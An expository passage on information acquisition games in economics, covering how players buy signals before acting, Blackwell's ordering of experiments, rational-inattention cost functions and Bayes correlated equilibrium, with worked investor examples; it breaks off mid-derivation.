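# Information Acquisition Games: Paying for Signals Before Acting, and Which Outcomes Can Result

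## A game in which players buy signals before they act

In game theory and economics, an information acquisition game is a model of people or firms who can pay to learn something before making decisions that affect one another. For example, bidders may have a painting appraised before an auction, investors may research a venture that will succeed only if others fund it too, and an airline may study demand on a route that a rival may also enter. *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (Jeong, 2025) models the airline case, with each carrier unsure of its own profit and free to choose how precisely to estimate it. In all these cases, the players choose what to learn based on the price of information and what they expect the others to do. An outsider can usually see the players' actions and the eventual outcomes, but not their research or what it cost.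 Much of the theory is therefore about which patterns of behaviour could arise at some price of information, and which could not arise at any price.

### The base game and the menu of experiments

Denti and Ravid (2023), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention*, split the model into two parts, which is useful because an analyst often knows a good deal about one and very little about the other.

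The better-known part is the base game, which lists the players, their possible actions, the possible states, the prior and the payoffs. The state is the uncertain fact that affects payoffs, and the prior is the probability of each state before anyone learns anything. In Denti and Ravid's example, two investors, Ann and Bob, can each fund project A, fund project B or leave their money in the market. One project is better than the other, and each is equally likely to be the better one. If both investors fund the same project, each gets 2 if it is the better project and 1 if it is the worse. Otherwise, each gets 0. These details fully specify the base game, which does not include what either investor knows about which project is better.

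The information technology gives each player a menu of experiments and the cost of each. An experiment is a rule that gives the probability of each signal in each state. For example, advice that names the better project four times out of five, whichever project is better, is an experiment with two signals, "A" and "B", and an accuracy of 0.8. A coin toss is also an experiment, but its accuracy is one half, so it gives no information about which project is better. Signals may also depend on things other than the state. If they depend on the slant of a newspaper that both investors read, for example, the two investors tend to make the same mistakes.

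At least one experiment on every menu is free, usually a useless one, so nobody has to buy. An experiment can be missing from the menu or prohibitively expensive, and Denti and Ravid point out that no observer could tell the difference. If each menu has only one experiment and it is free, the players have no choice about what they know, and the model becomes an ordinary game of incomplete information of the kind John Harsanyi introduced.

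### The order of play

Chance draws the state, and no player sees it. The players then simultaneously choose and pay for experiments, and no player sees which experiment another has chosen. Each player privately sees the signal from their own experiment, and then everyone takes an action in the base game.

Because purchases are secret, Ann cannot change what Bob does by skipping her research. He acts on what he expects her to have bought. If purchases were visible, a player might commission research partly to impress a rival, and the model would have to include the players' reactions to each purchase. Some real purchases are visible. For example, a company that wants to drill a test well on an oil tract before an auction often has to tell the auctioneer. The assumption of secrecy fits reading, private advice and thinking better.

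A player's strategy has two parts, an experiment and an action plan, meaning a rule for what to do after each signal. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing experiment, action plan or both while the others keep to theirs. In symbols, player *i* chooses an experiment *ξ* and an action plan to maximise

E[*uᵢ*(own action, others' actions, state)] − *Cᵢ*(*ξ*),

where *uᵢ* is the player's payoff in the base game, *Cᵢ*(*ξ*) is the cost of the experiment, and the expectation runs over states, signals and actions.

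Denti and Ravid call the first term the value of information. Here, to make examples easier to work through, the value of a signal means the amount it adds to the best payoff the player could expect without it. That baseline payoff does not depend on what the player buys, so both definitions lead to the same purchase.

The players choose among experiments before any signal arrives. Denti (2023), in *Unrestricted information acquisition*, notes that this makes the opening stage a real part of the game. In Harsanyi's treatment of incomplete information, by contrast, the stage before players learn their private information is only a mathematical device for describing their beliefs.

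### When one experiment is more informative than another

Suppose one adviser identifies the better of two projects, A and B, with probability 0.8, and a second does so with probability 0.6. If each project is equally likely to be better at the start, a report of "A" raises the probability that A is better to 0.8 when it comes from the first adviser and to 0.6 when it comes from the second. These numbers are from QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*. Anyone who has the first adviser's report can produce one as accurate as the second's by reversing it with probability one third. The altered report is right with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, whichever project is better. Economists call it a garbling of the original, meaning the original signal with noise added.

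The trick does not work in reverse, so an investor with only the weaker advice cannot imitate the better adviser. Suppose she writes down "A" with probability *s* after hearing "A", and with probability *t* after hearing "B". To match the better adviser, she needs 0.6*s* + 0.4*t* = 0.8 when A is the better project and 0.4*s* + 0.6*t* = 0.2 when B is. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *s* − *t* = 3, which is impossible because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. As QuantEcon explains, garbling can only pull beliefs back towards the prior, and no later processing of the signal can recover the lost information.

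In the Blackwell order, one experiment is less informative than another if it is a garbling of the other. The statistician David Blackwell's theorem says that this holds exactly when every decision maker, whatever their prior and payoffs, can do at least as well with the more informative experiment. One direction is easy, since someone with the better signal can always garble it and then act as if they had bought the worse one. The converse is hard. Blackwell proved it for two states in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with the result for experiments with finitely many outcomes and gave a new proof without that restriction. The theorem also applies to a player in a game as long as the other players' behaviour stays fixed.

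Many pairs of experiments cannot be ranked. For example, one test always reports "A" when A is better, but reports "B" only half the time when B is better. A "B" from this test is conclusive, while an "A" raises the probability of A only to two thirds. The alternative is an adviser who is right with probability 0.7. An investor who will fund A only if she is at least 68% sure of it can use the adviser's recommendation but not the test's "A". An investor who will fund B only if she is certain of it needs the test. Neither experiment is a garbling of the other, so the theorem does not determine which should cost more.

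### What a signal is worth to one player

In a simpler version of the example, Ann is the only player. The two projects are equally likely to be the better one, and she gets 1 for picking it and 0 otherwise. Without information, her expected payoff is 1/2 whichever she picks. With a signal of accuracy *q* ≥ 1/2, she follows the signal and her expected payoff is *q*. The signal is worth the difference, *q* − 1/2, and buying it makes sense if the price is at most that. A signal of accuracy 0.6 is worth 0.1 to her, one of accuracy 0.8 is worth 0.3, and a perfectly accurate one is worth 0.5.

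A signal has value only if it might change a decision, so its value to Ann depends on her prior as well as the adviser's accuracy. If she begins 90% sure that A is better, an adviser of accuracy 0.8 is worth nothing to her. A report of "B" would raise the probability of B only to about 31%, and she would still fund A.

A strictly more informative experiment need not be worth more to a particular player, because the Blackwell order covers all decision problems and the player faces only one. One of QuantEcon's experiments has three signals, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state and the same numbers in reverse order in the other. The middle signal is equally likely in both states, so it leaves Ann at even odds. Replacing it with a coin toss between the outer two signals produces a garbling with two signals and an accuracy of 0.75. Ann expects 0.75 from either version, because she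 would be guessing on the middle signal anyway, so she should not pay more for the three-signal version. If she also has a safe investment that pays 0.6 for certain, she takes it on the middle signal, and her expected payoff rises to 0.78, while the garbled version still yields 0.75.

### What a signal is worth when someone else is also choosing

Ann's payoffs stay the same, and a new player, Bob, gets 1 only if he and Ann both pick the better project. Bob can buy a signal of accuracy *q* whose errors are independent of those in Ann's signal.

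If Ann buys nothing and always funds A, Bob can win only when A is better. He earns 1/2 by funding A without a signal, and even a perfect signal about the state can't improve on that. If Ann instead buys a signal of accuracy *r* and follows it, Bob earns *r*/2 by choosing without a signal and *rq* by following his own signal of accuracy *q*, so his signal is worth *r*(*q* − 1/2).

If Bob is instead a rival, paid 1 only when he is right and Ann is wrong, the relation reverses. If Ann always funds A, Bob earns 1/2 by funding B without a signal, and again has no use for one. If Ann follows a signal of accuracy *r*, a signal of accuracy *q* is worth (1 − *r*)(*q* − 1/2) to Bob, which falls as *r* rises because he can win only when she is wrong.

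| What Ann does | Worth of a 0.8-accurate signal to Bob as partner | Worth of the same signal to Bob as rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always funds A | 0 | 0 |
| Follows a signal of accuracy 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Knows the state and picks the better project | 0.30 | 0 |

The signal, the prior and the state are the same in every row. To find out who buys, we have to solve for both players together. Suppose Bob is a partner and the only signal on sale has accuracy 0.8 and the same price for both players. The signal is worth 0.3 to Ann, so she buys it at a price of 0.2, and Bob, expecting this, buys it too. At 0.27 only Ann buys, and at 0.35 neither does. Bob's purchase depends on Ann's, even though he never observes it, because in equilibrium he correctly expects what she does.

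Bob might also prefer a signal about Ann's choice. According to Denti, players are motivated to learn both the state and what others know. If Ann follows a signal of accuracy 0.8 and Bob could see her choice, he would copy it and win whenever she is right. His expected payoff would be 0.8, compared with 0.4 from a blind choice. Seeing her choice is therefore worth 0.4 to Bob, the same as a perfect signal about the projects. Whether players can buy such signals depends on the information technology, and many models rule them out.

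### Where the models came from

Economists traditionally took what each player knows as given when solving a game. Around 2000, work on auctions and mechanisms (rules that turn what participants report into an allocation and payments) began to let players choose what to learn. Persico (2000), in *Information Acquisition in Auctions*, let a decision maker pay to make a signal more informative, and found that an auction's format affects how much bidders learn. Bergemann and Välimäki (2002), in *Information Acquisition and Efficient Mechanism Design*, asked whether a mechanism can give participants the right incentive to learn, when their learning is covert, and still allocate efficiently afterwards. Most models of information choice gave players few options. In a common one, a player either pays a fixed cost to learn the state exactly or pays nothing and learns nothing.

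In 2003, the macroeconomist Christopher Sims proposed a theory of rational inattention, in which people have more information available than they can take in, so their attention is scarce. They can choose a signal of any form, at a cost that depends on how much it reveals. Sims measured this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. In work on games, rational inattention now usually has a broader meaning. It requires that a player who can run an experiment can also run any garbling of it, and that strictly more informative experiments cost strictly more.

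A model that lets players choose from many signals must specify what each one costs, and nobody has observed a full set of these costs. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, a review of their own field, concede that the right cost function is not yet clear and expect it to differ across situations. They argue that the choice hardly matters for many qualitative conclusions, except in strategic settings, where it can determine whether a game has one equilibrium or several. Bergemann and Välimäki's survey, *Information in Mechanism Design*, had already argued that when participants choose their information, a designer should want mechanisms that do not depend on detailed assumptions about beliefs. Denti and Ravid respond by holding the base game fixed, considering every information technology consistent with rational inattention, and keeping only the conclusions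 that hold for all of them. A later version of the project, summarised in Ravid's *Robust Predictions in Information Acquisition Games*, extends the exercise to all learning technologies, including those that offer only a small, fixed set of signals.

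## What information costs

A cost function assigns each experiment a cost in the same units as the payoffs. Economists have proposed several, which make different assumptions about why learning is costly. To compare them, suppose again that Ann initially thinks projects A and B are equally likely to be the better one, and can buy a report that identifies the better one with accuracy *q*.

### Paying only for what gets used

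Rational inattention has two requirements, which Denti and Ravid call flexibility and monotonicity. Flexibility means that a player who can buy an experiment can also buy any garbling of it. Monotonicity means that a strictly more informative experiment costs strictly more. Together they imply that players pay only for information they use. Suppose Ann buys a report with three grades, "strongly A", "weakly A" and "B", and funds A on either of the first two. Flexibility lets her buy a coarser report that merges those two grades, and monotonicity makes it cheaper. She would make the same decisions with the coarser report, so buying the three-grade one was a mistake. A player who buys optimally therefore never holds two beliefs that lead to the same action, and an analyst can treat each signal as a recommendation to take a particular action.

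Many older models lack flexibility because players can choose only how precise their information is. For example, a firm can choose how many customers to survey, which determines how precisely it measures demand, but it can't buy a cheaper survey that reveals only whether demand is high enough to justify a new factory. In other models, a player observes the state plus normally distributed noise and chooses only the amount of noise.

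### Mutual information

The most widely used cost function comes from information theory. The Shannon entropy of a belief *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*θ*) ln *p*(*θ*),

where the sum runs over the states *θ*. Entropy is zero for someone who is certain and highest when all states are equally likely. For two equally likely states it is ln 2, or about 0.693. The mutual information cost of an experiment is

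*C* = *κ* [*H*(prior) − expected *H*(belief after the signal)],

where *κ* is the price per unit of information. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

After a report of accuracy *q*, Ann believes with probability *q* that the named project is better. The report therefore costs *κ*[ln 2 + *q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*)]. At *κ* = 1, the cost is 0.131 for an accuracy of 0.75, 0.368 for an accuracy of 0.9, and 0.693 for an accuracy of 1.

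In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay motivate the formula with a decision maker who learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed cost each. Shannon showed that the expected number of questions needed is proportional to the fall in entropy. The formula suits someone who has to work through information that is already available, which was the problem Sims had in mind. It is harder to defend as the cost of producing new information.

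### The logit rule

Mutual information owes much of its popularity to the simple behaviour it predicts. Let *π*(*θ*) be the prior probability of state *θ*, *u*(*a*, *θ*) the payoff from action *a* in that state, and *P*(*a*|*θ*) the probability that the player takes action *a* there. Averaged over states, the player takes action *a* with probability *P*(*a*) = Σ *π*(*θ*)*P*(*a*|*θ*). Since each action goes with a single belief, the action carries as much information about the state as the signal did. The player therefore chooses the probabilities *P*(*a*|*θ*) to maximise

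Σ*_θ* *π*(*θ*) Σ*ₐ* *P*(*a*|*θ*) [*u*(*a*, *θ*) − *κ* ln(*P*(*a*|*θ*)/*P*(*a*))],

with the probabilities in each state adding up to 1.

A small increase in *P*(*a*|*θ*) changes this sum by *π*(*θ*) times the term in square brackets. It also changes the two probabilities inside the logarithm, but those effects cancel. At the optimum, the term in brackets must then be equal for all the actions the player uses in a given state, because otherwise it would pay to shift probability from one to another. If *μ*(*θ*) is the common value, then *P*(*a*|*θ*) = *P*(*a*)e^((*u*(*a*,*θ*) − *μ*(*θ*))/*κ*). Making the probabilities add up to 1 removes *μ*(*θ*) and leaves

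*P*(*a*|*θ*) = *P*(*a*)e^(*u*(*a*,*θ*)/*κ*) / Σ*_b* *P*(*b*)e^(*u*(*b*,*θ*)/*κ*).

This is Matějka and McKay's rule. The player chooses the average probabilities *P*(*a*) to maximise Σ *π*(*θ*) *κ* ln(Σ*ₐ* *P*(*a*)e^(*u*(*a*,*θ*)/*κ*)). If the player has no reason under the prior to favour any action, these averages are all equal and cancel, leaving the multinomial logit formula, which economists had long used to describe choices among products or modes of transport.

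In Ann's matching problem, only the better project pays 1. The odds are even, so *P*(A) = *P*(B) = 1/2, and she picks correctly with probability e^(1/*κ*)/(e^(1/*κ*) + 1). That probability is 0.73 at a unit cost *κ* of 1 and 0.88 at a unit cost of 0.5. Halving the unit cost in this way raises her spending on information from 0.11 to 0.16 and her payoff after that spending from 0.62 to 0.72.

If Ann starts out favoring one project, that changes how often she picks each. Suppose she starts out 60% sure that A is better and the unit cost is 1. She then picks A 87% of the time when it is better and 48% of the time when it is worse. Whichever project she picks, she ends up 73% sure of it, just as she does when she starts at even odds. If she starts out more than 73% sure of one project, she funds it without buying any information.

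Because it depends on the prior, the rule also avoids a well-known objection to the ordinary logit formula. Suppose a commuter chooses a bus or a train with equal probability, and the city then adds a second bus that differs only in colour. The ordinary formula gives each option a probability of one third, so the train's probability falls even though the second bus offers the commuter nothing new. Matějka and McKay show that a rationally inattentive commuter treats the two buses as one option. They also show that a new option can make an old one more popular, which cannot happen in random-utility models such as ordinary logit. For example, an investor may put everything in a safe asset because research isn't worth the cost. If someone offers her a large bet on the state, research becomes worthwhile, and it will sometimes lead her to a risky asset she had ignored.

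Sims's 2003 model used the same measure of information but gave the decision maker a fixed channel capacity. Information is free up to *K* nats and unavailable beyond that. If *K* is 0.131, Ann reaches an accuracy of 0.75 whether a correct choice pays 1 or 1,000. She behaves as if information cost 0.91 per nat when the payment is 1 and 910 per nat when it is 1,000. A fixed limit is reasonable for someone who can't take in any more, but it rules out attending more closely when more is at stake. It also violates strict monotonicity, because a more informative experiment costs nothing extra below the limit.

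### When some states are harder to tell apart

In the logit rule, states matter only through their payoffs. *The Cost of Information* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018) shows why this is a problem, using a task in which people see 100 red and blue dots and earn a reward for saying which colour is more common. If every possible number of blue dots is equally likely, a mutual-information cost implies that people are right equally often with 51 blue dots as with 99. In experiments, accuracy rises smoothly with the difference between the numbers of red and blue dots.

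Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, trace this prediction to a property they call invariance under compression. If two states give the same payoff to every action, merging them into one state doesn't change behaviour. They study a broader family, called posterior-separable costs, with the form

*C* = expected *T*(belief after the signal) − *T*(prior),

where *T* is a strictly convex function. Mutual information is the case *T* = −*κH*. In general, *T* may differ from one prior to another. If the same *T* applies at every prior, the cost is uniformly posterior-separable. Caplin and colleagues prove that, within this uniform class, only mutual information satisfies invariance under compression.

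Other choices of *T* can make some states harder to learn about than others, and the problem stays manageable. With two states, an analyst plots each action's expected payoff minus *T* against the player's belief, then draws the concave envelope, which is the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plotted ones. If the envelope touches a plotted curve at the prior, the player buys no information. Otherwise the player learns, and ends up at one of the beliefs on either side of the prior where the envelope touches the plotted curves.

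Denti (2022), in *Posterior Separable Cost of Information*, observes that the rational inattention literature had assumed this form almost universally without a way to test it. He gives conditions for testing it and finds, using experimental data, that the assumption is convincing in some situations but not others. The assumption implies, for example, that a player never needs more actions than there are states. With two states, an investor can do as well as possible with two funds, however many are on offer.

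Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford's neighbourhood-based costs are posterior-separable costs designed for states that resemble one another. The analyst lists groups of similar states and gives each group *N* a weight *c_N*. In a simple version, the following sum replaces entropy:

Σ*_N* *c_N* *p*(*N*) *H*(*p* given *N*).

Here *p*(*N*) is the probability that the state is in group *N*, and the last term is the entropy of beliefs about which state in the group is the true one. With a single group containing every state, this is ordinary entropy.

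Suppose demand has four equally likely levels, each neighbouring pair of levels forms a group, and every weight is 1. Learning whether demand is in the upper or lower half costs 0.347, because it separates only one neighbouring pair, levels 2 and 3. Learning whether the level is odd or even separates all three pairs and costs 1.040. Under mutual information, answering either question costs 0.693. However, group-based costs require the analyst to choose the groups and their weights, and they have no known choice rule as simple as logit.

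### Constant marginal costs

Pomatto and colleagues start from the cost of producing information. If a company surveys customers by telephone, its hundredth call costs about as much as its first. Their main axioms are that running two independent experiments costs the sum of their separate costs, and that a 50% chance of running an experiment costs half as much as running it for certain. They also assume that equally informative experiments cost the same, and that costs vary continuously. These axioms leave only the log-likelihood-ratio cost,

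*C* = Σ*_i,j* *β_ij* *D*(*P_i*‖*P_j*), with *D*(*P_i*‖*P_j*) = Σ*_s* *P_i*(*s*) ln(*P_i*(*s*)/*P_j*(*s*)).

*P_i* is the distribution of signals in state *i*. *D* is relative entropy, which measures how strongly the signals favour state *i* over state *j* on average when *i* is true. The coefficient *β_ij* measures how expensive that evidence is.

With two states and coefficients that add up to 1, a report of accuracy *q* costs (2*q* − 1) ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). A report of accuracy 0.75 costs 0.549, and one of accuracy 0.9 costs 1.758, which is 3.2 times as much. Under mutual information, the more accurate report costs 2.8 times as much.

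The gap arises because the two formulas treat repeated reports differently. Suppose Ann buys two independent reports of accuracy 0.75. They agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and she is then 90% sure of the project they name. If they disagree, she is back at even odds. The two reports are therefore equivalent to a 62.5% chance of getting a single report of accuracy 0.9. Under the log-likelihood-ratio cost, the pair costs 0.625 × 1.758 = 1.099, exactly twice the cost of one report (0.549). Under mutual information, the pair costs 0.625 × 0.368 = 0.230, less than twice the cost of one report (0.131). The second report adds only 0.099 because the first has already removed some of the uncertainty.

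The difference grows as reports accumulate. Pomatto and colleagues consider a coin that lands on one side 80% of the time, when either side is equally likely to be the favoured one. Under mutual information, watching infinitely many flips costs only about 3.6 times as much as watching one. Under their own formula, the cost grows in proportion to the number of flips.

The coefficients can also reflect how similar two states are. When the state is a number, Pomatto and colleagues propose making *β_ij* proportional to 1/(*i* − *j*)², so that nearby values are harder to tell apart. They apply this to GDP per person, measured in whole dollars between 20,000 and 80,000. At the same accuracy, finding out whether the figure is odd or even costs thousands of times as much as finding out whether it is above 50,000. Under mutual information, the two questions cost the same if every figure is equally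 likely. Equal costs make sense for someone reading digits from a newspaper, but not for statisticians who have to measure the economy.

The coefficients need not be symmetric, so a test that can only refute a claim may cost far less than one that can only confirm it. For example, one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but looking at a few birds cannot confirm it. When the two states are equally likely, mutual information assigns the same cost to two tests that are identical except that the states are swapped.

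Constant marginal cost is a poor assumption when most of the expense is fixed, as in a laboratory that can run extra samples for almost nothing. The formula also makes conclusive evidence infinitely costly whenever the relevant coefficient is positive. Ann then could not buy the earlier test, whose "B" result was conclusive, although it costs only 0.216 under mutual information.

### A wider family

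Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025), in *Modeling information acquisition*, place most of these formulas in a family of costs based on f-divergences, which are measures of how far apart probability distributions are. They call the family f-information. The idea is to find the single distribution of signals, *α*, that best approximates the distributions in all the states, and to charge for the remaining distance:

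*C* = min*_α* Σ*_s* *α*(*s*) *f*(*P*₁(*s*)/*α*(*s*), …, *P_n*(*s*)/*α*(*s*)).

The function *f* is convex and equals zero when all the ratios are 1, so an experiment with the same signal distribution in every state has zero cost. Mutual information and every other posterior-separable cost correspond to particular choices of *f*.

The family also includes costs that are not posterior-separable. In one branch, called Csiszár information after the information theorist Imre Csiszár, *f* is an average over states of a function *φ* of each ratio. The choice rule resembles logit, with *α*(*a*) in place of *P*(*a*) and another increasing function in place of the exponential. If *φ*(*t*) = (*t* − 1)²/2, for example, a report of accuracy *q* costs (2*q* − 1)²/2 at even odds. Ann's accuracy in the matching problem is then 1/2 + 1/(4*κ*), so she becomes certain once the unit cost falls to 0.5, whereas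 under mutual information she doesn't become certain at any positive unit cost.

Each formula has a free multiplier, so only the ratios within a row are meaningful in the first three columns of the table. For the last column, we choose each multiplier so that Ann reaches an accuracy of 0.73 when a correct choice pays 1, and then double the payment.

| Cost function | Accuracy 0.75 | Accuracy 0.9 | Accuracy 0.75, run twice | Ann's accuracy after the payment doubles |
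|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.131 | 0.368 | 0.230 | 0.88 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 0.549 | 1.758 | 1.099 | 0.85 |
| Csiszár, *φ*(*t*) = (*t* − 1)²/2 | 0.125 | 0.320 | 0.191 | 0.96 |

An observer who saw Ann's choices at only one reward level could not tell which of the three costs she faced, so laboratory studies vary the reward.

The extra freedom means the analyst must pick a function *f* that nobody observes. Csiszár information also treats all states alike, so it can't explain why 51 blue dots are harder to judge than 99. For such cases, Bloedel and colleagues propose a posterior-separable cost called nested Shannon entropy. It describes a player who first learns which group of similar states contains the true one, then learns about the states within that group.

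### When the price depends on the buyer's beliefs

Under mutual information, the cost of the same report can depend on what a person already believes. A report of accuracy 0.75 costs 0.131 nats for someone who gives A even odds, but only 0.049 for someone already 90% sure of A. Under the log-likelihood-ratio cost with fixed coefficients, it costs both of them 0.549.

A model can reasonably let the cost of information depend on the buyer's beliefs or keep it independent of them. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out that a market price or the physical cost of producing information should be the same for every buyer, whatever they believe. The cost of attention may vary with beliefs, because a reader who is nearly sure of the answer may have little left to work out.

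Learning in stages also makes costs depend on beliefs. Bloedel and Zhong (2020) prove that if someone can gather information step by step, stop at any time, and keep the cost as low as possible, the expected cost must depend on the prior. For example, if a search takes longer when A is better, someone who thinks A is probably better expects the search to cost more. Bloedel and Zhong's result also supports using uniformly posterior-separable costs, which arise from this kind of learning under some further conditions. According to *The Indirect Cost of Information* (2018), Jeffrey Mensch, and separately Frankel and Kamenica, derived the same class of costs from axioms about how to measure information.

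In a game, a cost that depends on beliefs can cause problems, because a player's beliefs may depend on what other players do. Suppose a seller can pad a bill, and a buyer can pay for an audit that reveals whether the seller did. Under mutual information with *κ* = 1, the audit costs 0.693 if the buyer puts the probability of padding at 50%, 0.056 if the buyer puts it at 1%, and nothing if the buyer is sure that the bill is honest. This allows an equilibrium in which the buyer always audits, which keeps the seller honest, and the buyer is willing to do so because audits are free when the seller is certain to be honest.

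If the audit has a fixed fee, that equilibrium disappears. A buyer who is sure of the seller's honesty would skip the audit to save the fee, and the seller would then pad the bill. *Experimental Cost of Information* (Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2022) shows that in many cases a cost based on beliefs cannot be derived from any underlying cost of running experiments. It argues that this mismatch is central to the known difficulties with rational inattention in games, and that defining the cost on experiments instead helps to overcome them.

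Denti and Ravid's model avoids the problem because its players buy information only about things that chance determines, such as the state or the slant of a newspaper. The game's description fixes the probabilities of these things, so no player's behaviour can change them. Within one such game, an analyst can therefore turn any belief-based cost into a fixed list of prices for experiments. The distinction matters again if the analyst changes the prior and asks how behaviour will respond, because under mutual information the prices change with the prior. It also matters if players can pay to observe one another's actions, because the equilibrium determines the probabilities of those actions.

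## Describing an equilibrium by its outcome

Outsiders can rarely observe what players know. For this reason, Bergemann and Morris (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, describe an equilibrium by its outcome, which is the joint probability distribution of everyone's actions and the state. They ask which outcomes could arise with some information the players might have. This is often easier than solving the game for one particular set of signals.

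### From signals to an outcome

*Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) uses an example with a single investor. The state is good or bad with equal probability. Suppose investing gains her 0.5 in the good state and loses her 1 in the bad one, while staying out pays 0. She then invests only if she is at least two thirds sure that the state is good. An adviser gives her one of three reports.

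| Report | Probability in the good state | Probability in the bad state | Her belief that the state is good | Her action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Strong" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 | Invest |
| "Fair" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | Invest |
| "Weak" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 | Stay out |

We find the outcome by multiplying each probability by the prior, which is one half, and adding the results for reports that lead to the same action. The probability that the state is good and she invests is 0.45, and that it is good and she stays out is 0.05. The probability that the state is bad and she invests is 0.10, and that it is bad and she stays out is 0.40. These four probabilities are the outcome, which does not include the reports. An adviser who said only "yes" or "no", and said "yes" in 90% of good states and 20% of bad ones, would produce the same outcome.

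The calculation is the same with several players. Let *ξ*(*x*|*θ*) be the probability that the players receive the list of signals *x* in state *θ*, and let *σᵢ*(*aᵢ*|*xᵢ*) be the probability that player *i* takes action *aᵢ* after signal *xᵢ*. The outcome is

*P*(*a*, *θ*) = *π*(*θ*) Σ*ₓ* *ξ*(*x*|*θ*) Π*ᵢ* *σᵢ*(*aᵢ*|*xᵢ*),

where *a* lists everyone's actions and *π* is the prior.

### Obedience

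An outcome satisfies obedience if no player gains by replacing an action, whenever the outcome has the player take it, with another. In symbols, for every player *i* and every pair of actions *aᵢ* and *bᵢ*,

Σ *P*(*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*, *θ*) [*uᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*, *θ*) − *uᵢ*(*bᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*, *θ*)] ≥ 0,

where *a₋ᵢ* lists the other players' actions and the sum runs over those actions and the states. An outcome that satisfies these inequalities, and gives each state its prior probability, is a Bayes correlated equilibrium, or BCE.

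Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, prove that these are exactly the outcomes that can arise in equilibrium under some information structure. The proof is short, and Oyama's lecture slides, *Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (2023), give both halves of it.

One half shows that every equilibrium outcome is obedient. The investor above invests after two different reports. Investing after "strong" adds 0.30 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.10 to her expected payoff, and investing after "fair" adds 0.15 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.025. Neither is negative, because otherwise she would have stayed out after that report. Their sum, 0.125, is therefore at least zero, which is the obedience inequality for investing. The same reasoning works for any player and any pair of actions. If an action is at least as good as the alternative after each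 signal that leads to it, it is also at least as good on average over those signals. This holds for purchased information too, because the player has already paid for the signal when she chooses an action, so the cost cancels from the comparison.

The other half starts from an obedient outcome and constructs information that produces it. In this construction, a mediator sees the state, draws a list of actions with the probabilities that the outcome gives for that state, and privately tells each player only their own action. If the others follow their recommendations, a player who hears "invest" has exactly the beliefs that appear in the obedience inequality for investing, so following the recommendation is optimal. The outcome results when everyone follows. The mediator represents an information technology in which each player's menu contains one free experiment, whose signals are the recommendations.

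Every signal leads a player to some action, so an analyst can label the signal with that action without losing anything. Economists call this kind of argument a revelation principle. The mediator's recommendations are free, however. Under rational inattention, an outcome must also satisfy separation, which means that if two actions reveal different beliefs, no single action can be a best response to both beliefs.

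### Where the idea came from

Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974 for games with no uncertain state. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, illustrates it with the game of chicken, in which each of two players can yield or press on. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one presses on, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both press on, both get 0. In the example, a chance device chooses with equal probability among the three combinations in which at least one player yields, and tells each player only their own action.

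A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or press on, so yielding gives 4 on average and pressing on gives 3.5. A player told to press on knows that the other will yield, so pressing on gives 7 and yielding gives 6. Both therefore obey, and each expects 5. Without the device, no Nash equilibrium gives both players more than 4⅔. Both players already know the payoffs, so the signals help only by coordinating their actions.

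In *Five Legitimate Definitions of Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information* (1993), Forges compared ways of extending correlated equilibrium to games with an uncertain state and showed that they are not equivalent. A mistake in that paper led her to re-examine some of them in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* (2006). In her five definitions, the mediator can convey only information that the players collectively have. Bergemann and Morris let the mediator's recommendations depend on a state that none of the players knows. They concede that this would seem contrived if the aim were only to define an equilibrium concept. But an analyst who wants to cover every possible report has to allow it, because an adviser's report can tell an investor something that no player knew before. Denti and Ravid note that Forges also had a name for such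 outcomes, "universal Bayesian solutions".

### What one investor could do

With one investor and two actions, an outcome comes down to two numbers, the probability *p_G* that she invests in the good state and the probability *p_B* that she invests in the bad one. Obedience for investing requires

½ × *p_G* × 0.5 − ½ × *p_B* × 1 ≥ 0, or *p_B* ≤ *p_G*/2.

The obedience condition for staying out doesn't restrict the outcomes further, because she would stay out even with no information. The possible outcomes therefore form a triangle. At the first corner, she knows nothing and never invests. At the second, she knows the state and invests only when it is good. At the third, she always invests in the good state and half the time in the bad one.

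The third corner has the most investment, with an overall probability of 0.75. An adviser could produce this outcome by always recommending investment in the good state and recommending it half the time in the bad state. After hearing the recommendation, the investor is two thirds sure that the state is good, so she is just willing to invest, and her expected payoff is zero. A government that wanted as much investment as possible, and could commit in advance to a rule for advising her, would choose this rule. In work on information design, the adviser may be a real person or institution, but an analyst who only wants to know which outcomes are possible can use an imaginary adviser to find their limits.

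We can also use the inequalities to infer payoffs from observed behaviour. Suppose an observer finds that an investor invests in 80% of good states and 50% of bad ones, and knows that a bad investment loses 1. Obedience for investing requires the gain from a good investment to be at least 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so no information could explain her behaviour if the gain were 0.5. Obedience for staying out requires the gain to be at most 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, since otherwise she would do better to invest every time. The observer can therefore place the gain between 0.625 and 2.5 without knowing anything about the investor's sources.

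### A second investor

Now suppose there are two such investors, and each gets a small bonus *ε* if both invest. Consider outcomes that treat the two alike, and let *r_G* and *r_B* be the probabilities that both invest in the good and the bad state. Obedience for investing becomes

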